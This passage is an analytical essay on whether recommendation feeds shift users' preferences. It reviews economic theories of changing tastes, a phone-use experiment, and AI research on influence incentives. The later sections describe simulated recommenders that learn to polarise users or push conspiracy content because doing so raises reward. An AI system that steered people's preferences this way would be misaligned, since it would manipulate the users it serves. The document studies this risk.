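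Averages can hide whether people changed gradually or suddenly. An average shift of 0.01 standard deviations could mean that everyone moved by that amount, or that one person in a hundred moved by a full standard deviation and the rest didn't move. If a different one in a hundred made that larger shift each day, the average would climb steadily, as in the retention model, even though nobody had changed gradually. Premise 2 would then be false for the people affected.

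Götz and colleagues cite aspirin, whose correlation with avoiding heart attacks is only 0.03. Primbs, Pennington and colleagues reply in *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?* (2022) that the correlation is small because most people in the sample would never have had a heart attack anyway. A bulletproof vest would also seem to have a tiny effect in a study of people who mostly never get shot. So the aspirin example isn't evidence that small effects on a person build up. Primbs and colleagues add that researchers on implicit bias have claimed that small effects build up but haven't been able to demonstrate it.

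Anvari and colleagues argue that anyone who claims small effects accumulate should explain what would cause this and why opposing processes, such as habituation or deliberate resistance, wouldn't cancel it. They checked 48 citations of Götz and colleagues' paper and found that 31 used it to justify the importance of some effect, while none of the citing articles considered counterarguments. Anvari and colleagues' standard is the better one for judging feeds. Götz and colleagues are right that an effect can't be dismissed just because it is small, but the retention model gives limits of 0.02 and 0.5 for the same daily push, and only evidence can show which applies.

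Such evidence can be obtained, at least for judgements. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked people whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were sadder. After each answer, participants saw the answer of an AI biased towards "sad". The share of participants' first answers, given before they saw the AI's, that were "sad" rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last.

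Participants who saw other people's answers showed no such growth. But when the experimenters told participants that the human answers came from an AI, "sad" responses rose from 49.0% to 54.6%. Repetition alone was therefore not enough, and what people believed about the source mattered. The experiment measured judgements of faces over 300 trials, so it can't be used to estimate how much of a change in what someone wants would remain after a year.

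The effect of a single output therefore doesn't show which system will eventually have more influence. Suppose one feed pushes by 0.03 a day with a retention of 0.5, and another pushes by 0.01 with a retention of 0.98. On the first day, the first feed has three times the effect. By the seventh day, the second has the larger accumulated effect, and its limit is about eight times higher. But a regulator who assumed a retention of 0.98 for every feed would treat effects that are mostly gone in two days as though they lasted for months.

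## Economic theories of preferences that depend on experience

The retention model describes how far a taste moves, but not whether the person is better off afterwards. Economists have usually answered the second question by assuming that tastes don't move. If Ruth's ranking of evenings is fixed, an economist can judge any change in her life by whether she prefers it, so nobody else has to decide what singing is worth. The economist can usually infer her preference from what she chooses.

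This method fails once a feed can change the ranking. An evening of videos is worse for Ruth than an evening of singing by her January tastes, but better by her December tastes. Von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, compares the problem to a measuring rod whose length depends on the table it is supposed to measure. He thinks economists kept assuming that tastes are fixed for so long because they saw no other way to judge an economy by what its members want.

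### Galbraith and Hayek on where wants come from

Galbraith (1958), in *The Affluent Society*, argued that producers in rich countries create many of the wants they satisfy, largely through advertising. In the chapter "The Dependence Effect", he imagines a man whom demons attack each morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware, chamber pots or orange squash. If the demons came on their own, it would make sense to help him find the goods. But if he had raised the demons himself, and each attempt to satisfy them stirred them up further, he might wonder whether he needed more goods or fewer demons.

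Galbraith argued that rising sales don't prove that customers are better off, because a firm that creates a want and then satisfies it may leave the customer no better off than before. Similarly, if the feed produced Ruth's wish to watch, her hours of viewing are weak evidence that it benefits her.

Hayek (1961), in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'*, replied that beyond food, shelter and sex, people learn what to want by seeing what others enjoy. Nobody would want to read novels if no one had ever written any, but it doesn't follow that novels are worthless. Ruth also learned to love singing in the choir, and if learned wants didn't count, that love would count for no more than her love of the feed.

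Hayek is right that a want's origin doesn't determine its worth, so we can't establish premise 4 just by arguing that a taste must be bad because a company's software produced it. But Galbraith's narrower point still holds. If a feed created the demand for it, hours of viewing can't show that the feed is good for people.

Hayek also argued that no single producer determines what people want, since each is only one influence among many. That was a reasonable description of soap advertising in 1961, but a feed has more control because it adjusts to each of Ruth's reactions. It still competes for her evenings with her sister, who phones her, and the choir, which writes to her.

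### Stigler and Becker's fixed tastes

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed that tastes are the same for everyone and never change, but that a person's stock of experience and skill, which they called consumption capital, does. Someone who listens to a lot of good music gets more enjoyment from each later hour of it, even though her desire for musical enjoyment stays the same.

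On this account, Ruth's tastes did not change during the year. She learned which creators are funny and what a load-bearing wall is, so an hour of videos gives her more than it did in January. Meanwhile, she fell out of practice as a singer. A possible remedy is a month of rehearsals, which might rebuild the skill she lost.

Stigler and Becker objected to explaining behaviour by tastes because, as von Weizsäcker puts their view, such an explanation is a tautology. If the only evidence that Ruth has come to like watching is that she watches more, then the liking does not explain the watching. That is a fair warning for anyone who infers a preference shift from viewing data. But their own account is open to a similar objection, since one can attribute almost any change in behaviour to unobserved capital. Their account also does not undermine premise 3, because the feed changed which evening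 Ruth would choose, whether it did so by changing her tastes or her consumption capital.

### Becker and Murphy's model of addiction

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, applied the idea of a stock to goods such as cigarettes. In their model, a person's enjoyment depends on present consumption, c, and on a stock of past consumption, S. The stock grows with use and decays at a rate δ:

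change in S = c − δS

This is the retention model again, with r = 1 − δ. The stock can do two things. It can make one more unit of the good more appealing, and it can make the person worse off overall, as when years of smoking damage the lungs. A person who looks ahead weighs today's enjoyment against that later damage. In the version of the model with quadratic utility, past use raises present use when:

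(σ + 2δ) × b > k

Here σ is the rate at which the person discounts the future, b is how much an extra unit of stock adds to the appeal of consuming one more unit, and k is how quickly the damage from each extra unit of stock grows as the stock gets larger.

For example, suppose σ is 0.05 a year, b is 0.4 and k is 0.3. If the stock decays at a rate of 0.5 a year, the left side is 0.42, which is more than 0.3, so past use leads to more use. If it decays at only 0.1 a year, the left side is 0.10, and past use leads to less use. This is because a far-sighted person is more careful with a habit whose effects will last for years. For someone who ignores the future altogether, σ is in effect infinite, and any b above zero is enough for past use to lead to more use.

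This model can produce runaway growth, as the retention model does when feedback is strong. Here, it happens when an extra unit of stock raises consumption by more than δ.

Becker and Murphy assume that addicts foresee how today's use will change tomorrow's desires, and start only if the whole path looks worthwhile. Applied to Ruth, this means that in January she foresaw how she would feel about the choir in December, considered it and installed the app anyway. If that were true, a regulator would have little reason to protect her from the change. The assumption can be tested, because a person with this foresight who knew that watching would become expensive next month would cut down now, so that her habit would be weaker when the price rose.

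### The Digital Addiction experiment

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) ran such a test as part of a larger experiment in *Digital Addiction*. They define addiction as habit formation, in which use today increases demand tomorrow, combined with a self-control problem, in which people use more today than they would have chosen in advance. Becker and Murphy's model is a special case of theirs in which people pay full attention to the future and have no self-control problem.

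The researchers recruited American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not reveal the topic, and the final sample was 1,933 people. From spring to summer 2020, an app on each person's Android phone recorded every five seconds which other app was on the screen. The researchers focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which the average participant used for a total of 153 minutes a day at the start.

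A randomly chosen quarter of participants could earn a bonus for using these apps less. The bonus paid $50 for each hour they cut from their daily average over three weeks, up to $150. That works out to about $2.50 for each hour of use they gave up. They learned of the bonus three weeks before it began. The table compares their use with that of participants without the bonus.

| Period | Difference in daily use |
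|---|---|
| Three weeks before the bonus | 5 minutes less |
| Three weeks of the bonus | 56 minutes less |
| First three weeks after it ended | 19 minutes less |
| Next three weeks | 12 minutes less |

The bonus cut use by 39% while it lasted, and some of the effect remained in the fourth to sixth weeks after the payments stopped. The effect's later drop, from 19 minutes to 12, is a better guide to retention than its initial drop from 56 to 19, because most of the 56 minutes was a direct response to the money. About 63% of the 19-minute effect remained three weeks later, which corresponds to a daily retention of about 0.98.

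This estimate matches the highest value in the earlier retention table, which lends some support to premise 3, though it comes from two rounded averages and measures minutes of use. At that rate, an effect would still fade once its cause ended, so the result does not support the idea of a permanent change. The experiment was too short to detect hysteresis.

The test of foresight contradicted Becker and Murphy's theory. Participants predicted quite accurately that the bonus would keep reducing their use after it ended. But most of the five-minute reduction before the bonus came early in the waiting period, whereas a forward-looking person would cut down most just before the payments began. In the second half of that period, the reduction was about 2 minutes, while full foresight would have produced one of 16 minutes. Allcott and colleagues conclude that people know about habit formation but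 choose as though they weren't paying attention to it. If Ruth is like the participants, her installing the app in January doesn't show that she accepted what followed.

In a separate randomisation, 60% of participants got a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and most people could extend it only after a delay, if at all. Nobody paid them to use the tool, but 89% set a limit that would have restricted their earlier use, and 78% still had one in the last weeks of the study. The tool reduced use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks, although participants spent roughly half of that time on other apps on the same phone. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks. Their willingness to pay to restrict themselves strongly suggests that they expected to overuse the apps otherwise.

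Allcott and colleagues then used a model to estimate long-run effects. In the model, self-control problems cause 48 of the 153 minutes, or 31% of use. About half of this comes from habit formation, because giving in today increases demand later. The model assumes that demand is linear and that the habit decays by a constant proportion. It also predicts that the effect of the limits will grow as habits weaken, but the measured effect shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and suggest that people may lose some motivation to keep to their limits, or that habits respond differently to money and to self-imposed limits.

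The bonus for cutting down raised an index of well-being slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people could concentrate better and were less distracted. Neither the bonus nor the limits had a statistically significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety.

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) restates these findings for policymakers and adds several caveats. The study took place at the start of the pandemic, when people used their phones more than usual, though their feelings about their phone use were similar to what they reported for 2019. Platforms have changed since then, and short videos have become far more common. The participants weren't representative of American adults, and weighting the results to match the population makes the estimated self-control problem larger. The researchers also guided people through setting their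 limits, so offering the tool alone would probably have had less effect. No participants were under 18.

### Habit without regret

Allcott and colleagues stress that habit formation alone does not necessarily make anyone worse off, since it could reflect learning or investment that benefits the user. Someone who watches more repair videos because she now understands them has a habit in their sense, and so does Stigler and Becker's music lover. Their definition is broader than the one in the first section because it also includes real changes in taste, which the experiment can't separate from habits in the narrower sense.

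In their view, the harm comes from self-control problems, which habits make worse. They call a design feature addictive if people choosing in advance would rather not have it, and engaging if it makes people want to allow themselves more use in future. Both kinds of feature increase viewing time. They ask for more research on how to tell the two apart. The distinction matters for litigation as well as policy now that a jury has found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms.

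Ruth would pass this test easily. In December she wouldn't set a limit on the app or pay for a tool that enforced one, and if asked in the morning, she says she wants to spend the evening watching. The model compares what people do with what they would have chosen beforehand, given the habit they already have, so a taste that the feed built up over eleven months is part of the standard for judging the twelfth. About 42% of participants said they were happy with how much they used their phones. Some of them may be like Ruth, and others may have found an amount that suits them.

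The model represents the missing information with a parameter for the direct effect of accumulated use on well-being, which could be positive or negative. Allcott and colleagues couldn't estimate it from their data, and they say that this prevents a full welfare analysis. They suggest that after a longer period of lower use, people might find more peace of mind or might miss their friends online. They also report dollar figures, though none measures the value of a change like Ruth's. They most recently estimated the yearly cost of self-control problems at about $20 billion for the United States. People who use a platform more than they would like can still get a lot out of it, and Allcott and colleagues cite estimates that a single platform can be worth between $50 billion and over $300 billion a year to its American users.

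### Von Weizsäcker's chains of small improvements

Von Weizsäcker has worked since 1971 on how to judge whether someone is better off when her tastes have changed. His proposal depends on preferences being adaptive. Suppose a woman living in Berlin would prefer to live in Paris. If her preferences are adaptive, she will still prefer Paris once she has moved there and got used to it. More generally, preferences are adaptive if, for any two ways of living x and y, whenever someone used to x prefers y, she would still prefer y to x after getting used to y. Fixed tastes are a special case that satisfies this condition trivially.

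Adaptive preferences can still conflict, since Ruth prefers whichever of singing and watching she is used to. To resolve the conflict, von Weizsäcker asks whether a chain of small steps leads from one to the other, with each step an improvement by the tastes she has when she takes it. She might start by watching for ten minutes after rehearsal, which she prefers to not watching at all. Once she is used to that, she prefers half an hour of watching and a shorter phone call, and later she prefers to miss the occasional rehearsal. Von Weizsäcker assumes that people would choose a chain of improvements over staying where they are, even if they know that their tastes will change along the way. The theory requires no other comparison between different tastes.

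The ranking would be useless if such chains could run in a circle, since Ruth would then be better off at every step yet end up where she began. Von Weizsäcker gives a short proof that they can't, by also assuming that any way of living gives the most satisfaction to someone who is used to it. Suppose Ruth is used to spending her evenings singing and gets 6 units of satisfaction from them. She moves to a mixed evening that gives her 7, which rises to 8 as she gets used to it. Then she moves to an evening of mostly videos, which gives her 9 and eventually 10. Going back to singing would be an improvement only if it gave her more than 10, but it can never give her more than 6, the amount she gets when she is fully used to it.

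Without the extra assumption, adaptive preferences are not quite enough. A version of von Weizsäcker's own counterexample has Ruth choosing between three kinds of evening:

| What Ruth is used to | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choir | Videos | Choir | Reading |
| Videos | Reading | Videos | Choir |
| Reading | Choir | Reading | Videos |

Each row is a consistent ranking, and getting used to an option never turns her against a move she wanted to make. Yet she goes from choir to videos, then to reading, then back to choir, and prefers every move. Von Weizsäcker assumes that people can vary the amounts of each good smoothly, that more of every good is always better, and that the rankings produced by different experiences differ in a regular way. Under these assumptions, adaptive preferences never produce such a circle.

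Conversely, a second theorem shows that if no chain of improvements is circular, and if a person's choices under a given budget always settle on the same result whatever her initial tastes, then there is a fixed ranking behind her changing tastes. Economists can use this ranking as a constant standard for comparing options. One option ranks above another exactly when a chain of improvements leads from the lower option to the higher one.

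von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, contrasts this with "anti-adaptive" tastes, which turn against whatever a person has. Someone like this enjoys change for its own sake. An outsider could lead her from one improvement to the next and bring her back to the start with nothing gained.

### A feed that steers

These theorems assume that only a person's own past consumption shapes her tastes. A feed that offers Ruth videos and lets her get used to the ones she picks comes close to meeting this assumption. Even so, the second theorem may fail, because it requires her to end up in the same place wherever she starts. In the earlier hysteresis example, where she ended up depended on how far her tastes had already shifted when she deleted the app. Von Weizsäcker accepts that when the starting point matters, people are likely to reach an outcome that is better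 than the nearby alternatives but not the best they could have had.

A feed that steers tastes causes a deeper problem. Suppose Ruth is used to dog videos, and the software mixes in clips of people she admires talking about their kitchens until she would rather watch renovation. After she switches, it steers her back to dog videos in the same way. She prefers each switch when she makes it, yet after two switches she is back where she started. Her tastes might be adaptive if the feed left them alone, but they now depend on what the feed does as well as on what she is used to, so the proof doesn't apply. It would apply if every different set of clips counted as a different good. But then Ruth would never have the same evening twice, so proving that she can't return to an earlier one would not be reassuring.

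Steering someone's tastes in one direction is worse than steering them in circles, because a test for circles can't detect it. If a feed moves Ruth steadily from singing to watching, and she prefers each step to the one before, the change counts as progress on von Weizsäcker's definition. A different feed might have moved her from watching to singing in equally welcome steps, and that would count as progress too. The two feeds imply opposite rankings of the same two evenings, so whoever controls how her tastes respond also controls the ranking used to judge the change.

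In *The Normative Co-evolution of the Market Economy and Democracy*, von Weizsäcker (2017) treats influence by other people as a separate case, legitimate only if the influencers compete with each other. He also counts imitation as a form of adaptive preference and would allow advertising in most cases. It is debatable whether feeds meet the competition condition. Apps compete for Ruth's evening, and thousands of creators compete within each app, but a single company's software selects which of them she sees.

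Competition may not protect app users from having their tastes changed. In a review of *Phishing for Phools*, a book by the economists Akerlof and Shiller, von Weizsäcker (2016) describes their example of food shops that put sweets near the till. A shop that refused would lose out to its rivals. Similarly, an app that left its users' tastes alone might lose those users to one that didn't. Von Weizsäcker still defends a presumption that people's choices serve their interests. Causal evidence can override it, as research on lung cancer did for cigarette advertising, but the government bears the burden of proof. For feeds, the government would have to show both that a feed changed people and that the change was bad for them. That standard is demanding, but a regulator could meet it with the right data.

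Bowles (1998) argues in *Endogenous Preferences* that markets and other economic institutions shape people's values and personalities as well as distributing goods, which is a reason to doubt that competition could ever leave tastes unchanged. Part of the evidence is sociological research which found that parents whose jobs let them direct themselves value independence in their children more than parents whose jobs require them to follow orders. People learn at work what gets rewarded and apply it at home, even if no employer intends it.

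Even without the feed, then, Ruth's job, her choir and television would still shape what she wants, so the right baseline is her preferences under those other influences. Bowles's argument also implies that economists shouldn't leave preferences to other fields, since an economist who ignores how a policy changes what people want can neither predict its effects nor evaluate them coherently. Unlike a labour market, a feed adjusts to each person's reactions, so it could come to promote whatever changes in taste improve its score, even if nobody at the company wants that.

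## Why an optimising system may change what its users want

Suppose a company trains its software to predict which videos Ruth will click. The software's accuracy can improve because it gets better at predicting or because Ruth gets easier to predict. If she comes to click only on renovation videos, even a very simple program would be right almost every time. Training that rewards accuracy rewards both kinds of improvement equally, because the score doesn't reflect what caused the improvement.

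A system has an influence incentive when it scores best on its training objective by changing the person, whether or not anyone at the company knows this. This matters for premise 3 because influences that training reinforces for raising the score would tend to shift people in the same direction, rather than mostly cancelling out as random influences do.

### Hidden incentives

An incentive to change users can exist without affecting what a system does. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive "present" if changing users would raise the system's score, "revealed" if the training method would discover this given enough data, and "pursued" if the trained system acts on it. A feed trained only on the next click may have an incentive that is present but not revealed, because its training doesn't connect tonight's video with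 next month's clicks.

In one experiment, a program played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move to test how well such incentives stay hidden. Defecting earned half a point more in the current round, but cooperating earned a full point more in the next. A program trained to maximise only its score in the current round should therefore always defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did.

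The researchers then added a second layer called population-based training, which trains many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. Copies that happened to cooperate scored better and spread. In large populations, the copies often ended up cooperating, although each one's own training still counted only the current round. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, sometimes failed even without the second layer, and kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. So a designer can't assume that short-sighted training has removed an incentive.

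Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where seeing an article raised a user's interest in its topic. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, and it also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that stronger systems may pose a risk that weaker ones don't. But the researchers assumed that articles change people's interests, so the simulation can't show how easily real people's interests change.

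In the same simulation, users who disliked what they saw came back less often, and after a few hundred steps usually only one type of user was left. A company could therefore see its predictions improve because people with unusual tastes had left, even if nobody's tastes had changed.

One possible remedy is to rotate programs among groups of users, so that no program benefits from changes it made earlier. This worked well in the prisoner's dilemma but failed on the simulated news site.

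### A feed that polarises its users

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), Kasirzadeh and Evans studied reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward over a series of actions. They traced a causal path from recommendations to the user's interests, then to later clicks, then to reward. A system that can raise its reward through this path can learn what they call user tampering. The system exploits tampering when it makes any recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' interests.

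In their simulation, a recommender shows a user 30 political posts, choosing each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One moderately left-wing user starts with a 30% chance of clicking a left-wing post, 25% for a centrist one and 10% for a right-wing one. They assumed, based on research about polarisation, that seeing posts from the opposing side makes users more likely to click on posts from their own, up to a 75% chance.

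With left-wing users, the trained recommender began by showing mainly left-wing and centrist posts, which revealed the users' leanings. In the second quarter it switched to mostly right-wing posts, which these users rarely clicked. In the second half it showed mostly left-wing posts, which they now clicked more than before. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Its recommendations couldn't polarise the centrist user, who got posts that matched their existing tastes.

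The second quarter is the best evidence of tampering, because merely matching people's tastes would not involve showing them so many posts they were likely to ignore. The recommender used the same strategy on four kinds of user that were not included in its training.

However, a crude rule that recommended at random for the first ten posts and then stayed with whichever source had the best record earned about as much reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept producing the polarising strategy even though a safer one did nearly as well. The result also suggests that a company that looked for the polarising strategy could sometimes remove it with little loss of reward.

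### Carroll and colleagues' model

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) built a general model of the problem. The usual model of a system that acts step by step has a set of situations, a set of actions, and probabilities for how each action changes the situation. A reward function rates each step, and the aim is to find the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest total reward.

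Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of them, written R_θ, where θ is the person's cognitive state. This state includes anything that affects how the person rates a step, such as beliefs, moods and preferences. The system's actions can change θ, so the same evening of videos might be worth 2 points under Ruth's January reward function and 9 under her December one.

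They define influence by comparison with a policy of doing nothing. A policy π influences the person over H steps if:

P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1} | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1} | doing nothing)

A system's policy influences a person if the person's likely path through different states differs from the path they would have taken without the system. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best by that objective influences the person. The horizon, H, is the number of steps over which the system adds up reward.

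This definition is broader than user tampering because it includes side effects. An objective that rewarded a feed for choosing videos at random would count if those videos happened to change Ruth, even though the change did not raise the feed's score. The broader definition is more useful for judging harm, since Ruth ends up equally changed either way. The narrower one is better for predicting the direction in which a system will shift its users' preferences.

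A case is "normatively ambiguous" when there is no single policy that the person would rate best in every state they could reach. Someone then has to decide which states' ratings count.

### Bob and the conspiracy videos

Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. He goes back to normal as soon as the system does nothing. His rating of each action depends on his state at the time:

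| Bob's state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the system maximises the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them. The first push scores −100 because natural Bob hates it, but each later push scores +100.

| Horizon | Always push | Never push |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −100 | 10 |
| 2 steps | 0 | 20 |
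| 3 steps | 100 | 30 |
| 10 steps | 800 | 100 |

Pushing is the better policy from the third step. It is ethically unclear whether the system should push, because natural Bob would rate three pushes at −300 in total and influenced Bob at +300.

One defence of the sum is that if natural Bob really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should score the first push low enough to outweigh everything after it. Carroll and colleagues reply that influenced Bob could then raise his own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop. The sum also assumes that a point means the same to both versions of Bob, which is doubtful.

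Bob changes completely after one push, so he doesn't fit premise 2. When changes are slow, high retention also gives the system more reason to cause small shifts. Suppose a push makes Ruth watch one more minute tomorrow, and this gain then fades as her shift does. The push adds 2 minutes in total if daily retention is 0.5, and 50 minutes if it is 0.98. If the push reduces her viewing today by ten minutes, because the feed has to show her something she doesn't yet like, it increases her total viewing only at the higher retention. Even at that retention, a system that counted only the following week would gain less than 7 minutes and would have no reason to make the push.

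### Long horizons

Carroll and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a long enough horizon always creates an incentive for influence. Their theorem covers cases with finitely many situations and no chance events, in which the person has two possible states, θ₀ and θ₁, and can never return from θ₁ to θ₀. Let r̄ be the average reward per step in the long run, rated by the person's state at each step. The condition is that, for some policy π and some positive number ε:

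r̄(π, s₁, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε

The first term is the average reward from following π after the change, starting from situation s₁. The second is the highest average reward from the original starting point, s₀, under any policy π₀ that never changes the person. If the first exceeds the second by more than ε, the policy with the highest total reward changes the person whenever the horizon is long enough.

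The proof works because causing the change takes a fixed number of steps, which limits how much the system loses, while the benefit keeps growing. With Bob's numbers, the first push leaves the system 110 points behind where it would be if it did nothing. Each later push recovers 90 points, so the system is ahead after two more. If each later step recovered only 0.01 points, catching up would take 11,000 steps, or about a month at one video per step and the 332 videos a day that users in the *SILC* study averaged.

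A feed that maximises viewing easily meets the condition, which requires only that some possible change would make the person watch more on average. The theorem also makes the much stronger assumption that the change is permanent, which amounts to complete hysteresis. But a system can sometimes gain from a temporary change, as it does from pushing Bob, whom the theorem doesn't cover because he recovers as soon as the pushing stops. A bigger limitation is that the theorem describes the best policy, which actual training may never find.

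### Why short horizons don't solve the problem

Making the system consider only the next step can fail to solve this problem, as clickbait shows. Suppose a trusting reader gives an ordinary article 10 points and a misleading headline 15, but after being misled gives everything 2. A system that considers only the next step chooses the headline. Over two steps, the headline followed by anything earns 17 points, while two ordinary articles earn 20, so a system that looks further ahead won't start with clickbait.

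The reader here has lost trust in the site, which is a change in belief rather than preference. Tastes could change in the same way if whatever held someone's attention tonight also happened to change what they wanted tomorrow.

Carroll and colleagues identify three effects of a longer horizon. It makes more kinds of influence possible, because some take many steps. It gives the gains from slow influence time to outweigh the early losses. It also takes delayed losses into account, so some harmful influence stops being worthwhile. They report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait, and they warn that the same change could let a system learn to make people addicted. They also construct an artificial case in which influence is optimal at every odd horizon and suboptimal at every even one, so there is no general rule about which horizon is safest.

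### Whose ratings should count

If no horizon is safe, a designer could try changing what the system maximises. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table gives the best policy for Bob under each, assuming he starts in his natural state and the system runs for at least three steps.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Best policy for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at each step | Push |
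| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | Push |
| Initial reward | Bob as he was at the start | Do nothing |
| Natural-shift reward | Bob as he would have been at each step without the system | Do nothing |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob at each step, with all influence forbidden | Do nothing |
| Myopic reward | Bob as he is now, for the next step only | Do nothing |
| Privileged reward | One version of Bob, which the designer picks | Depends on the choice |
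| Unanimous improvement over inaction | Every version of Bob, none of whom may do worse than under inaction | Do nothing |

A recommender that learns to increase total engagement maximises something close to real-time reward. This objective favours turning people into more generous raters, even if they would object both before and after the change. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person initially gives 5 points for being left alone and 0 for being influenced. Once influenced, they give 25 and 20. The person prefers to be left alone in both states, but over any horizon longer than one step, influencing them produces the highest total because they then rate everything higher.

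Final reward is worse because it leaves out every earlier objection. It favours pushing Bob even when there is only one step, because he approves by the end. It would likewise count only Ruth's contentment in December, whatever she had wanted in January.

A system that maximises users' initial ratings gains nothing by winning their approval later, but it can still gain by influencing them. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the software learns his ratings, the highest-scoring policy is to keep him one. Initial ratings can also favour influence that the person comes to regret. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. A system that maximises his initial ratings pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he now rates every step at −10.

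Natural-shift reward uses a standard that changes as the person's preferences would have changed without the system. If Ruth would have tired of the choir anyway, the feed could follow her new taste. But the would-be poet would have kept his ambition without the system, so this objective still pushes him into a life he hates. In the clickbait example, the system keeps serving clickbait because the objective uses the ratings readers would have given if the site had never misled them and they still trusted it. The objective also doesn't reward the system for helping someone change for the better in a way that wouldn't have happened otherwise.

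A privileged reward avoids such problems only if the designer picks the right version of the person. Some philosophers have proposed using what people would want if they were fully informed and thinking clearly. But nobody can observe the ratings such a person would give, and choosing a stand-in requires the same value judgement the designer hoped to avoid.

Myopic reward leaves natural Bob alone, but it permits clickbait and makes a system worse at anything that needs planning. Constrained real-time reward rules out all influence, including much of what makes a tutor or a therapy chatbot useful.

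The last objective, which Carroll and colleagues call ParetoUD, allows influence only if every version of the person would rate the result at least as highly as inaction. Among the policies that pass, it picks one where no alternative would be better for one version without being worse for another. In one example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Every version of Taylor thinks staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career. But for Bob and the would-be poet, the only policy that passes is doing nothing. Each additional version of a person may rule out more policies, so few might pass for someone who could change in as many ways as Ruth.

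Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either permit unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. They say only that there may be no simple solution, and a few toy examples can't prove that no better objective exists. But they also make a more general argument. Suppose Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates the nudge beforehand, but once energised she is glad of it and wants more. Her ratings are the same as Bob's, so no formula that uses only those ratings can make the system nudge Diana but leave Bob alone. Anyone who wants that result needs a formula that also includes something about the change itself, such as whether it was legitimate.

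Two years later, Kanwal and Tran built on the model and took the criticism of ParetoUD further. They argue that requiring unanimity makes alignment trivial unless the designer adds a way to evaluate changes in preference. They consider influence on preferences unavoidable and not bad in itself, and they want designers to govern it openly. Carroll and colleagues agree that systems will affect what people want whether or not anyone models it, so the two groups differ mainly in emphasis. Kanwal and Tran also object that the model has no layers of value. With such layers, a designer could let a feed change what Ruth wants to watch tonight but not her long-term commitments. The designer would still have to decide which layer to protect.

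### Do real feeds plan ahead?

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that most recommenders in use optimise engagement over short horizons. X's published score, for example, adds up predicted reactions to one post. If feeds don't optimise over long horizons, the theorem about long horizons may seem irrelevant to them.

However, a feed can behave as though it planned ahead without any explicit planning. Suppose its software predicts how long Ruth's whole session will last after each video, and always shows the video with the longest predicted session. YouTube optimised session watch time in roughly this way in 2016, according to Carroll and colleagues. Suppose also that the company running Ruth's feed retrains the software on sessions the feed produced. The new predictions reflect how the feed follows up each video, so a video that prepares Ruth for later ones gets a longer predicted session.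 The retrained feed then chooses videos differently, which produces new data for the next retraining.

Carroll and colleagues argue that, if the predictions are accurate enough, repeating this process leads to the same policy as reinforcement learning over the full session. The relevant horizon is therefore that of the longest-running measure in the training objective. A feed that maximises the chance that Ruth returns next month has a horizon of at least a month, even though it picks one video at a time. Real feeds only approximate this, because their predictions contain errors, their users change for other reasons, and many feeds filter or reorder the results to add variety. How much these factors weaken the incentive is still unknown.

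Choosing between versions of a feed could have a similar effect. If a company ran twenty versions for three months and kept the one whose users watched most, it would be doing by hand what population-based training did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. Unless the company checked, it would not know whether the winning version was better at finding videos people like or at changing what they like.

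### What counts as doing nothing?

The definition of influence depends on an inaction policy, and it isn't obvious what inaction means for a feed. It could mean showing Ruth videos by date, showing the most popular ones, or not having the app at all. The feed may have changed her a great deal compared with having no app, but very little compared with the rival app she would otherwise have installed. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as inaction, and they admit the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

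They accept that the baseline is hard to define in practice, and argue that designers should be more careful about influence where defining it is especially hard. That is sensible advice for a designer, but a regulator comparing two companies needs both to use the same baseline. The difficulty matters less for the incentive itself, because a feed that maximises viewing over a year can gain from changes that make Ruth watch more, whatever the baseline. The baseline matters most for measuring how far her preferences have shifted, and for ParetoUD, which needs it to decide what the system may do.

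### Training objectives as a risk factor

Two feeds could show Ruth the same renovation video in March for different reasons. One picks it because she will probably watch to the end, and the other because people who see such videos in March tend to open the app more often in June. The companies train their feeds to maximise different things over different periods, and reviewing the video wouldn't reveal this.

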